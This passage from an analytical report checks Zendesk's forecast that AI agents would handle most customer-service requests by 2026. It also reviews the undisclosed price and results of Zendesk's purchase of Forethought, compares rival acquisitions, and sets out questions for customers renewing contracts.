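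Marsh's staffing figures are a better test of the forecast. Customers said they would need 12 to 15 percent more full-time employees without Zendesk's AI. If AI agents were finishing half of all requests, and those requests would have taken people as long as the rest, customers would need twice as many human agents without the AI. An increase of 12 to 15 percent implies that AI has taken over only about 11 to 13 percent of the work people would otherwise do.

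AI agents tend to get the quick questions, so their share of requests is probably higher than their share of the work. If a typical automated request would have taken a person half as long as other requests, AI's share of requests would be around 19 to 23 percent. For the share to reach half, a person would have to answer about seven or eight automated requests in the time one ordinary ticket takes. That is possible at a company where most people ask where their parcel is, but it seems unlikely as an average. The survey is small, though, and the staffing figures are customers' own estimates.

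### Leading customers and the average

Even if every figure for Zendesk's leading customers is right, its customers as a whole could be well below half. Suppose the leaders receive 20% of all requests and their AI agents resolve 85% of them, while AI agents resolve 30% at everyone else. The overall share is then

$$0.20 \times 85\% + 0.80 \times 30\% = 41\%$$

For the total to pass half, either the remaining customers would have to reach about 41%, or the leaders would have to receive more than 36% of all requests. The second could be true, because large companies may have both the most tickets and the most engineers to connect an AI agent to their systems. Zendesk hasn't published how requests are split among its customers.

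In spring 2026 Intercom reported that Fin's average resolution rate was 67% across more than 7,000 customer teams and had risen every month. Intercom's later page *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* gives 76%. An average across customers is better evidence than a list of successful ones, and these figures make Zendesk's forecast look plausible for conversations that reach an AI agent.

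But Intercom's figures also have limits. Under its pricing rules, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved by Fin even if the customer simply doesn't ask for more help. The average resolution rate across businesses can also differ greatly from the share of all requests that AI resolved. If nine small shops each had 100 conversations and a resolution rate of 80%, and one large retailer had 9,100 conversations and a rate of 30%, the average rate would be 75%, but AI would have resolved only 34.5% of the conversations.

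An AI agent's resolution rate normally leaves out requests the agent never receives. If Fin takes part in only 60% of a company's requests and resolves 67% of those, it resolves about 40% of the total.

### Phone calls

Many of the requests that AI agents miss are phone calls. In July 2026, Zendesk said that voice made up 40% of contact centre volume and was growing. If a company with that mix had no AI on the phone, AI would have to finish more than 83% of its other requests to reach half of the total. If AI finished one call in five, it would have to finish 70% of the other requests.

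Contact centres aren't typical of every service department, and our shop may get hardly any calls. Some organisations have also automated the phone much further. Florida Prepaid, which runs college savings plans, uses Salesforce's voice agent for 75% of calls in business hours and all calls after hours, according to *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026). But "handling" a call may only mean answering it. If nobody is on duty at night, the AI agent handles every call, including the ones it can't help with.

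Zendesk's contact centre product was still small in July. In its first year it had secured just over 100 "opportunities", a sales term that can include unsigned deals. One deployment had 4,000 seats. Calls to Zendesk's customers are therefore unlikely to have pushed AI's overall share of requests past half this year.

### More requests and the same human work

AI can also come to handle more requests than people without reducing the number that people handle. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a month, of which AI resolves 300 and human agents resolve 700. Because AI answers instantly, customers start sending another 500 simple questions a month that they wouldn't have asked before, and AI answers them all. AI then handles 800 requests a month, while human agents still handle 700.

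Eggemeier thinks something like this is happening. He told Tutova that he had contacted companies' customer service about ten times in a week, more than in the whole previous year, and that the human share was shrinking because automated work was growing so fast. One customer in Marsh's study shows the effect on a larger scale. It took on about 17,000 extra tickets a month without adding staff, an increase of 22%, so its total must have risen from about 77,000 to 94,000. Avoiding new hires is valuable, but the example doesn't show that the company's existing human agents had less to do.

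Customers' own AI assistants could inflate the count much more. A person waiting for a parcel might write to our shop once, while an assistant could check every six hours for three days, producing 12 interactions. Eggemeier expects that conversations between AI agents could be the majority of interactions in 2027, though in Zendesk's own survey only 52% of consumers were comfortable relying on such assistants for everyday tasks. If he is right, the number of interactions will be a very poor measure of how much service a company provides, and it would be better to count customers or orders.

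Some requests never appear in companies' records. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that, when they had a service problem, they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as a company's own chatbot. Someone who learns from ChatGPT how to reset a router never opens a ticket. In a sense AI has handled that request, but the company can't count it among those its own AI agent handled, and the requests that do arrive will tend to be harder.

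### Surveys of companies and customers

The most direct evidence about companies in general comes from Salesforce, which also sells AI agents. In spring 2025, it surveyed 6,500 service professionals, who estimated that AI was handling 30% of cases and expected it to handle half by 2027. Their forecast is close to Zendesk's but puts the halfway point later.

A second survey, Salesforce's *State of Service*, covered 3,075 people in 13 countries in March and April 2026. It reports that where companies use AI in resolving cases, the AI works autonomously 40% of the time. If AI were involved in every case, it would therefore resolve 40% of them alone, which is a rough upper limit. If it were involved in three quarters of cases, it would resolve 30% alone. Either way, people would still have a part in most cases.

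The respondents didn't know that Salesforce was paying for the survey, which makes their answers more reliable, but they gave estimates rather than counts. The 40% may also be an average across respondents, in which case the true share of cases could be higher if a few huge companies have very high rates.

The survey's adoption figures also suggest that AI agents handled less than half of requests. In the spring, 66% of service organisations used AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier. If the other third received a proportionate share of requests, AI agents would have to finish about 76% of requests at the organisations that used them to account for half of the total. Intercom claims a similar average, but only for conversations that Fin takes part in.

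In Gartner's customer survey, use of companies' own chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022, which is even harder to reconcile with the forecast. If AI agents were about to overtake people at most companies, more customers should have been using them by early 2026. The survey may undercount these customers, because people may not realise that an AI agent wrote an email or answered the phone, and may take "chatbot" to mean the scripted kind. It also covers only the beginning of the year.

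Service managers expected the change to come later. In April and May, Gartner (2026) asked 199 of them which channels were most valuable. They chose live chat and phone but predicted that AI chatbots would lead in two years. These answers concern value rather than the number of requests, so they are only weak evidence against the forecast. The managers' spending on AI had risen by 38%, while their total budgets had grown by 2%.

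Zendesk announced in November that 72% of business leaders in the UK thought there would be more AI agents than human ones within two years (*72% of UK Business Leaders Expect AI Agents to Outnumber Human Agents*, 2026). This is weak evidence for the forecast, since one AI agent can talk to thousands of customers at once and the number of agents therefore has little to do with the number of requests.

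### Salesforce's and Klarna's own service

Two large companies have reported enough about their customer service to test the forecast on their own requests. In May 2026, according to Fisher, Salesforce said that AI on its help site and support line had handled 4 million inquiries in 15 months, twice as many as its human agents. The Miami Herald makes the narrower claim that AI handled twice as much as human agents "on that same channel", so the comparison may leave out requests that reached people by other routes.

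According to a page on Salesforce's website, the AI agent has a resolution rate of more than 63%, and the support team still receives around two million requests a year. That would be 2.5 million requests over 15 months, about the same as 63% of 4 million conversations.

So AI took part in far more conversations than people received, but it resolved about as many as people received. This calculation is rough because the page now covers more than five million conversations and doesn't date the two million. Some requests that reached people may also have been ones the AI agent had failed to resolve. Still, whether AI is clearly ahead depends on what you count, even at Salesforce, which is about as favourable a case as one could find because it has its own technology and a large help site.

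At Klarna, the Swedish payments company, AI's share of chats passed half much earlier. Klarna's assistant took part in 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million.

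Klarna had by then also scaled back its plans to replace people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that the company had "overpivoted" on AI. According to Sacra, Klarna has been recruiting human agents from its own customers, who can log in when there is demand. Sacra also reports that Klarna wants people to serve its most valued customers while AI answers the easy questions. A company whose AI handles more than half of its requests can therefore still decide that it has too few human agents.

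### What is known about the results for customers

Customer satisfaction figures are mostly reassuring. In Marsh's survey, average satisfaction rose from 81.2 to 85.3. But 39% of the improvement came from AI that scores conversations and helps managers coach their teams, and part of the rest came from Copilot, so the figure doesn't measure satisfaction with AI agents. HR Dive reported that satisfaction at Salesforce stayed steady as AI took on more inquiries.

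Customers' own views are more mixed. In Gartner (2026), 50% said service was easier when companies used generative AI. Salesforce cites a survey by the research firm Metrigy in which fewer than 44% of consumers trusted AI to handle their service needs, though 64% of retail customers said it had exceeded their expectations. Service professionals seem to overestimate customers' trust, since 65% of those in Salesforce's survey thought their customers fully trusted AI.

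The rate at which customers return with the same problem after AI has finished a conversation would be more useful than any of these figures, but none of these companies publishes it. Forrester's imaginary company cut its contacts per order by 25%, but it did so by improving its products and help pages, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI agents failed. One manager Forrester interviewed said that before using Zendesk, their company barely knew how often customers had to come back about the same problem. Many companies that now report AI resolution rates may never have had a comparable figure for their human agents.

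### Customer service jobs

If AI had taken over most of the work, employers should need far fewer human agents, and some do. Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to HR Dive. A health and wellness company in Forrester's study went from 700 Zendesk licences to 500 in a year while its subscribers increased from 2.3 million to 4 million. Its licences per subscriber fell by nearly 60%, although the company had changed much besides its AI agents.

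Such large cuts aren't typical. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service managers in September and October 2025 and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. A larger share, 63%, were shrinking their teams gradually by not replacing everyone who left. The survey also found that 85% were giving human agents additional duties and 75% were moving some of them into new roles.

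These percentages count employers, not jobs, so a company that lays off five people counts as much as one that lays off five hundred. They also mix what managers had done with what they intended to do, and Gartner itself expects half of the organisations that planned to cut their service staff significantly because of AI to have dropped those plans by 2027.

Gradual cuts of this kind are consistent with Marsh's finding that customers avoided hiring 12 to 15 percent more people, but not with AI already doing most of the work. AI could still complete most requests if those are the quick ones.

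### Reaching a person

Most customers want to be able to talk to a person, even if they are willing to try an AI agent first. In Zendesk's survey, 84% wanted a human option, and in Gartner's, 87% called it essential. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human agent. Gartner also found that customers are less likely to use an AI tool again after being forced through several failed attempts with it. A company that hides its human agents to raise its resolution rate may therefore get fewer conversations for its AI agent to resolve.

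In Salesforce's survey, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let people ask for a human representative at any point, so the rest either don't allow it or allow it only at certain stages.

Spanish law now requires certain companies to provide a human agent when a customer asks for one, according to the law firm Garrigues. They must also respond to 95% of requests within three minutes, assess their service every year and publish the results with an audit report. The preamble to *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) bases the law on the state's constitutional duty to protect consumers. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and applies to certain companies because of their size, whatever their sector, according to *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), a circular from the Spanish employers' association CAEB. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply,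 according to Fernández de Pedro's *New Spanish customer service law shifts luxury retail-client relationships*.

The three-minute rule may be the expensive part for a company that relies heavily on AI. Even if its AI agent finishes 85% of requests, the company needs enough people on duty for a Monday morning when the website is down and everybody asks for a person.

The European Union has no equivalent that covers all sectors. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, EU law doesn't allow a chatbot to be the only way to contact a company, but consumers talking to a chatbot have no general right to demand a person. The European Commission could add such a right through its Digital Fairness Act, which the German law firm Heuking (2026) reported it planned to propose in the fourth quarter of 2026. The proposal would still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so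 it can't affect this year's figures.

### Which versions of the forecast hold up

In early December 2026, the answers differ by whose requests are in the count and what "handle" means:

| "Handle" means | Zendesk's most advanced customers | All Zendesk customers | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give some real help | Supported | Undecided | Undecided, but doubtful |
| Finish alone | Supported, on Zendesk's word | Undecided, but doubtful | Almost certainly false |
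| Solve the problem | Undecided | Undecided, but doubtful | Almost certainly false |

Zendesk's forecast can't have referred only to the first column, because AI was already handling more than half of requests at SeatGeek and Lyon's airport in December 2025.

The spring survey by Salesforce is the main reason to reject the claim that AI finishes more requests than people across all companies. AI's share was at most about 40% by the respondents' estimates, and a third of organisations had no AI agents. The share has probably risen since, but it would have had to rise very quickly to put AI ahead by December, and even faster to put it ahead for the whole year. The stricter claim, that AI solves more requests than people, is even less likely to be true, because AI can't have solved more requests than it finished.

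The middle column is the fairest test, because Zendesk knows these customers best and was speaking to them. Intercom's average of 67% across thousands of companies shows that AI agents can finish most of the conversations they receive. But some phone calls and other requests never reach an AI agent, Forrester's figure is 30%, and Marsh's survey found only modest staff savings. This evidence makes it more likely than not that human agents still finish more of the requests Zendesk's customers receive than AI agents do. However, the Forrester figure is 17 months old and Marsh's sample is tiny, so a total from Zendesk's own records could easily overturn that judgement.

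## What the purchase cost and what it has delivered

Forethought could be a good purchase even if Zendesk's forecast proves wrong, depending on what Zendesk paid and what it has done with the company since. Neither company has disclosed the price, and no press report appears to have uncovered it in the almost nine months since the announcement.

### What is known about the price

The best clue to the cash price is that Forethought is Zendesk's largest completed acquisition. *Zendesk Moves to Expand Agentic Service Capabilities with Forethought Acquisition* (Willing, 2026) reports that it was the largest deal "in nearly 20 years", which is Zendesk's whole history. Zendesk had earlier agreed to a far bigger deal, the $3.9 billion purchase of SurveyMonkey's owner, but later announced that it had terminated that agreement.

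That sets only a low minimum, because Zendesk's earlier deals were small. Denne, in *Zendesk focuses on sales with latest purchase*, reports that Zendesk paid $45 million for the analytics company BIME and about $15 million each for two others. Denne thought Base, a sales software maker that Zendesk bought in 2018, had probably cost more than BIME. Base had raised at least $52 million and had about 150 employees, while BIME had 40.

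Zendesk's accounts from when it was a public company slightly raise the minimum estimate of Forethought's price. In May 2019, Zendesk bought Smooch, a Montreal company that connects businesses with messaging apps, on undisclosed terms, according to Torys' *Zendesk acquires Smooch Technologies and unveils next generation of conversational messaging experiences* (2019). Zendesk reported spending $70.9 million on acquisitions that year, net of cash acquired. If nearly all of that went to Smooch, Forethought cost more than about $70 million.

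The only available guides to the maximum price are rough totals of Zendesk's spending on acquisitions, and they don't agree. Forrester counts more than fifteen acquisitions since 2022, including Forethought, for over $500 million. Stone (2026), in *Zendesk's Forethought Acquisition*, counts seven in three years, also for over $500 million. Enterprise Times calls Forethought the fifteenth since the buyout, but reports that Zendesk spent almost $500 million in 18 months. The AI Economy puts spending on AI deals at $500 million over two years.

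The counts may differ because some include small deals. Forrester names seven companies, the same number as Stone, and the others may resemble a purchase from June 2026, when Zendesk bought intellectual property from a Berlin startup called beams and took on members of its team. The spending figures are harder to reconcile, because $500 million can be the total for both 18 months and three and a half years only if Zendesk spent almost nothing in the first two years.

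If the true total is close to $500 million and includes Forethought, Forethought cost less than that. At a price between $70 million and $500 million, Zendesk could have gotten a bargain or seriously overpaid.

The roughly $117 million that Forethought raised from investors doesn't narrow the range of possible prices, because a buyer pays for what it expects the company to be worth to it. Fin, a competitor, raised more than $200 million and sold this year for about $3.6 billion, up to 18 times as much. At that multiple, Forethought would have cost about $2.1 billion, roughly four times what Zendesk reportedly spent on all its recent deals combined. Some startups also sell for less than they raised. Forbes listed Forethought in 2022 among startups that might reach a billion-dollar valuation, but that was a prediction made four years before the sale.

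### Why Zendesk bought instead of building

Zendesk already had AI agents, based on its 2024 purchase of Ultimate, and could have kept developing them. Its main argument for buying Forethought as well was that the deal would bring its product plans forward by more than a year.

But Ryan McGrew, a vice president of product at Zendesk, said in April that deep integration of the two products would take several months to a year, as Stone reported. If Zendesk needs that long and still saves more than a year, it must have expected to spend from a year and a half to more than two years building the same things itself. That is believable for phone calls and for work in a browser, where Forethought already sold products, but nobody outside Zendesk can check it because the original plan isn't public.

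Buying Forethought also gave Zendesk a product to sell during the integration. Zendesk began selling it as an add-on on 4 June, ten weeks after the deal closed (Zendesk, 2026).

Another attraction was that Forethought's agents work on top of competitors' software. A company that keeps its tickets in Salesforce has little use for an AI agent that runs only in Zendesk, but it could buy Forethought's. Stone expects that once these agents are part of a company's daily work, Zendesk will find it much easier to persuade the company to move everything to its platform. Customers who chose Forethought because it didn't sell ticket software may be unhappy that Zendesk owns it.

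Zendesk may also have wanted to stop a competitor from buying Forethought. It hasn't said so, but a rival owner could have caused problems for companies that used Forethought with Zendesk.

### AI revenue and the talk of a second listing

The purchase also serves a sales target. Zendesk expected to finish 2025 with $200 million in annual recurring revenue from AI, up from nothing two years earlier, according to The AI Economy's *Zendesk Says AI ARR Could Hit $400M to $500M in 2026* (2025). Its total annual recurring revenue was about $2 billion. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day, so it can be higher than what a growing company earned that year.

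Zendesk's target for the end of 2026 is $400 million to $500 million, which would require growth of 100 to 150 percent in a year. Its target for 2028 is $1 billion. If it reached $500 million in December 2026, it would need to grow about 41 percent a year to reach $1 billion by the end of 2028, so the 2026 target is much harder.

Eggemeier explained the ambition by comparing Zendesk's revenue of roughly $2 billion with the cost of labour, which he put at more than $20 billion. A company that charges for work people used to do can try to earn some of that larger sum. But Zendesk would need about 200 million more paid resolutions a year, at $1.50 each, to add $300 million in revenue. It will need slightly fewer because Copilot and other AI products also bring in money.

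In the same interview, Eggemeier said that Zendesk was producing five billion automated resolutions a year. Even if all $200 million of its AI revenue came from resolutions, that would be only four cents each. Fin reports more than two million resolutions a week, or a little over 100 million a year, at a list price of $0.99 each. Most of Zendesk's five billion must therefore be things it doesn't charge for separately, and the figure is probably a much looser count than the verified resolutions it bills for. Revenue is a better guide to how fast customers are adopting Zendesk's AI, because it counts only what they have agreed to pay for.

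Eggemeier told the Brazilian business site NeoFeed that Zendesk counts only new AI products in its AI revenue, and criticised companies that add a few features to an old product and relabel its sales as AI revenue. Forethought's subscriptions presumably count towards the 2026 total, so some of this year's growth will be revenue that Zendesk bought. Neither company has published what those subscriptions were worth in March.

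In March 2026, Zendesk (2026) confirmed the $200 million for 2025. It doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, so we can't tell whether it is on course for this year's target.

The headline of Tutova's November interview says that "a second IPO lurks in its future". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market, and Zendesk would be returning to the market after its 2022 buyout. Private equity firms normally sell the companies they buy within several years, to another buyer or to the public, so the idea isn't surprising. The prospect of an IPO also gives Zendesk's owners a reason to want fast AI growth now. A listing would be useful to customers because Zendesk would have to publish audited accounts, which might finally show what it paid for Forethought, as its old accounts roughly do for Smooch.

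### What competitors paid

Several larger companies have made similar purchases. ServiceNow, which sells software for IT and other departments, agreed in March 2025 to buy Moveworks. NiCE, which makes contact centre software, agreed to buy the German company Cognigy that July.

Salesforce agreed to a larger acquisition in June 2026, buying Fin for about $3.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*). Fin, formerly Intercom, had renamed itself after its AI agent in March. Salesforce expected to complete the purchase between November and January, but announced its completion on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026).

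On 2 November Salesforce announced another agreement, to buy Cresta, whose AI agents take phone calls for Marriott, Comcast and Alaska Airlines. Salesforce didn't give a price. The Information reported $2.7 billion in *Salesforce Acquires Startup Cresta for $2.7 Billion*, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Dina (2026) repeats the figure in *Salesforce to buy voice AI start-up Cresta for a reported $2.7bn* without verifying it.

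| Buyer and company | Price | What the company makes | What the buyer needed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, Moveworks | About $2.85 billion | An AI assistant and search tool for employees | An easier way for employees to use its software | Closed in December 2025 |
| NiCE, Cognigy | About $955 million | AI agents for calls and chats | Stronger AI agents for its contact centres | Closed in September 2025 |
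| Salesforce, Fin | About $3.6 billion | An AI agent for customer service, with its own language models | An agent that companies can launch faster than Agentforce | Closed on 10 September 2026 |
| Salesforce, Cresta | $2.7 billion (reported) | AI agents for phone calls, and live coaching for human agents | Better phone service | Agreed; expected to close between February and April 2027 |
| Zendesk, Forethought | Undisclosed | AI agents for customer service, with tools that draft their instructions | Self-improvement, voice and work on rivals' software | Closed on 26 March 2026 |

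Even Cognigy, the cheapest of the four companies with a known or reported price, cost almost twice the $500 million that Zendesk has supposedly spent on all its recent deals, so Zendesk was buying cheaper companies. These prices can't be used to estimate what Forethought was worth because the companies differ too much. Fin brought Salesforce more than 30,000 customers and a help desk business of its own. If Fin collects $0.99 for each of two million resolutions a week, it earns about $103 million a year from them, and Salesforce paid 35 times that. Including income from seats would lower the multiple. Forethought hasn't published its income from either source.

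Salesforce bought Fin even though it already had Agentforce and far more money than Zendesk to develop it. This makes Zendesk's claim that buying Forethought saved time more believable.

It also means that Zendesk's advantage may not last. Companies using Fin describe in plain language when a procedure should start and what it should do, connect it to other systems and test it on simulated customers. A dashboard then shows suggested improvements. By September, Salesforce owned close to most of what Zendesk had bought in March, as well as a proprietary language model called Apex. Fin said in February that Apex solved 2.8% more support requests than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then new, but that lead is small and general models have improved since.

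### The March promises in December

Zendesk made several specific promises in March that can be checked individually. Four launches since then are relevant: the Forethought add-on in June, specialised agents in September, agents for employee service in October and the Outcome AI Platform in November.

| Promise in March | What Zendesk has launched or sells | Does it use Forethought's technology? |
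|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents | Agents for online shops, and agents that companies build themselves (September); agents for employee requests (October) | Unknown. They resemble the promise, but Zendesk announced them without mentioning Forethought |
| Self-improvement | Forethought's Discover, which drafts Autoflows; Self-Improving Zendesk (November) | Discover does. Self-Improving Zendesk resembles the promise |
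| Autonomous workflows | Forethought's Autoflows; Zendesk's Advanced Action Flows (October) | Autoflows do. Advanced Action Flows resemble the promise |
| Voice | Forethought's phone agent, through the add-on | Yes, though it was on sale before the purchase |
| Work in systems without APIs | Browser Agent, which Forethought launched in 2025 | Yes, but it is unclear whether Zendesk's add-on includes it |
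| Uninterrupted service for Forethought's customers | The product is still on sale, with no widely reported break in service | Not applicable. Only customers can confirm it |
| Sale without the Zendesk platform | Available since 4 June | Yes. Zendesk kept this promise |

Forethought was already selling everything in the table that certainly uses its technology. Someone who was a customer in February has probably seen little change so far. McGrew promised some early improvements in April, such as noise cancellation for phone agents, which should help with misheard names and email addresses. The clearest public sign of integration is in billing, where Zendesk's dashboard shows whether a Zendesk or a Forethought agent handled each conversation.

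The most important launch since then for a business like our shop came in September, when Zendesk introduced a ready-made commerce agent that can manage orders, resolve delivery problems such as a late parcel, and handle refunds. It connects to the shop software Shopify and the payment company Stripe. Zendesk is also working with Riskified, a fraud prevention company, to help shops decide which refunds to approve.

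In March, Zendesk said its specialised agents would combine Unleash and Forethought with its own AI agents. They may well do so, but there are reasons to think Forethought contributed little to the September launch. By then, customers had been running agents they built themselves for seven weeks, so that part of the launch was ready by the end of July, only four months after the purchase closed. Zendesk also had an agent-building tool in early access in March 2025, a year before it agreed to buy Forethought. The launch also sorted agents by industry, with financial services, media and technology to follow, whereas in March 2026 Zendesk had sorted them by whether a company serves businesses, consumers or its own staff.

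The October agents fit the March description better, since they serve a company's own employees. Zendesk said that the workflows behind them had saved customers 500,000 hours in five weeks. It reached that figure by counting six million runs and assuming that each saved five minutes, but a run that an employee has to correct afterwards might save nothing.

These workflows also fall short of what Zendesk promised in March, which was that the AI agent itself would design the steps for handling a complicated request. With Advanced Action Flows, an administrator describes what should happen, the software drafts the workflow, and the administrator tests and refines it before an agent uses it. Most companies will still prefer this approach for tasks such as issuing a refund or setting a new employee's access rights. In October, Advanced Action Flows was still in early access, with general release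 due within weeks.

The promise of self-improvement has also become more modest. Zendesk's agents were supposed to "improve autonomously over time", but in November Zendesk described Self-Improving Zendesk as something that "helps teams" find and fix the causes of problems, which is closer to how the existing tools work.

McGrew's one-year timeline for deep integration runs until April 2027, so it is too early to call the missing parts broken promises. The claim that the purchase would "immediately" give customers something new is harder to defend.

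### Overlapping products

After about fifteen acquisitions, Zendesk sells several products that do the same job. In May, Forrester called the range impressive but warned that it contained "many overlapping capabilities". It advised customers to watch whether Zendesk combined the products into one suite or left them as a "collection of tools". It also found Zendesk's AI strong but not especially different from competitors' AI.

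Forethought's products overlapped almost completely with Zendesk's. Both companies had an AI agent that talks to customers, a tool that drafts replies for human agents, software that sorts incoming tickets, a way to find missing help articles, and automatic scoring of conversations.

This can cause trouble for a company that uses both. Suppose our shop runs Forethought's Solve in its chat window and Zendesk's Copilot for its human agents. If the shop decides to refund deliveries that are more than three days late instead of more than two, somebody has to update the Autoflow, the Copilot procedure and the help article. If they forget the Autoflow, a customer whose parcel is exactly three days late gets a refund in the chat but not from a human agent. The two products may also score the same conversation differently, and then the manager has to decide which score to believe.

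Zendesk says everything will eventually work as one platform. McGrew said competitors would find the "full stack" hardest to copy, meaning that Zendesk supplies every layer from the ticket to the AI agent. There is a good argument for this. If one system holds the tickets, the help articles and the records of what the AI agent did, a shop can change its refund rule once, and software can trace a wrong refund back to the sentence that caused it. Forrester agrees that combining this data is Zendesk's biggest advantage, but says Zendesk still has to prove it through the integration.

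Some of Zendesk's recent launches, though, work across platforms instead of bringing everything onto one. The agents it introduced in September can also run in Salesforce and ServiceNow, and Zendesk Bridge, introduced in November, lets companies connect other makers' AI agents to Zendesk. Companies with mixed software will find both useful. But now that Zendesk's own agents can run on rivals' software, one of the main differences between them and Forethought's agents is gone.

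That leaves Forethought's agents without an obvious long-term role. In April, Stone reported that Zendesk's own AI agents would remain its primary offering and that, for now, its Suite Enterprise plans wouldn't include Forethought. Zendesk could keep both sets of agents, move Forethought's best features into its own agents and retire the rest, or do the reverse. The second seems most likely to me given what Zendesk said in April, but it hasn't announced an end date for any Forethought product.

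### What to ask before renewing

A Forethought customer whose contract ends this winter has some bargaining power, because Zendesk wants more AI revenue and will not want to lose existing subscriptions. A salesperson's answers give the customer little protection unless they are written into the contract.

A customer considering renewal should first ask how long the product will exist. A one-year renewal signed in December 2026 runs eight months past the end of McGrew's timetable, so any merger of the two products could well happen during the contract. The customer should ask how much notice Zendesk will give before it retires Solve or any of the add-ons, and who will convert the Autoflows if it does. Twelve months' notice would be reasonable. A converted Autoflow should be tested as a new procedure even if its wording hasn't changed, because a different agent will follow it, so the customer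 needs time to run both versions on the same tickets.

On data, the first thing to establish is whose terms apply, Forethought's old ones or Zendesk's. Ghoche said in April that before GPT models existed, Forethought had to train its models on customers' past conversations, as Stone reported. A customer from those years could ask:

- whether any model trained on its conversations is still in use
- whether Zendesk may now use those conversations to improve products for other companies
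- how long Zendesk keeps them, and whether it will delete them on request

The purchase poses the most risk to companies that keep their tickets outside Zendesk. Zendesk has promised to keep selling to them, but it hasn't promised that they will get new features at the same time as everyone else. They should ask for a list of the features that work only with Zendesk, and for a deadline for repairing the connection to their own ticket software if it breaks. For companies that use Salesforce, the ticket software and the AI agent now come from direct competitors. Salesforce now has less reason to accommodate Forethought, especially since it can sell Fin instead.

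The price may change at renewal even if the product stays the same. The customer should find out whether renewing means moving to Zendesk's way of counting and charging for resolutions, and ask for a quote based on its last three months of conversations. Companies that buy Forethought through Zendesk can't switch off extra charges, so a monthly cap is worth negotiating. At Zendesk's list prices, a shop that commits to 400 resolutions a month pays $600. If a week of late deliveries pushes December's total to 1,000, the other 600 cost $2 each and the bill triples to $1,800.

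Last, the customer should find out what it can take with it if it leaves. The policies in its Autoflows are ordinary text and should work elsewhere with some editing. The actions, test scenarios and conversation records took more work to build up and are harder to move. The customer should ask for all of these in a format that other software can read, and for a refund of prepaid fees if Zendesk retires the product before the contract ends. Ideally, it should test the export before signing, using one real Autoflow and a month of conversations.
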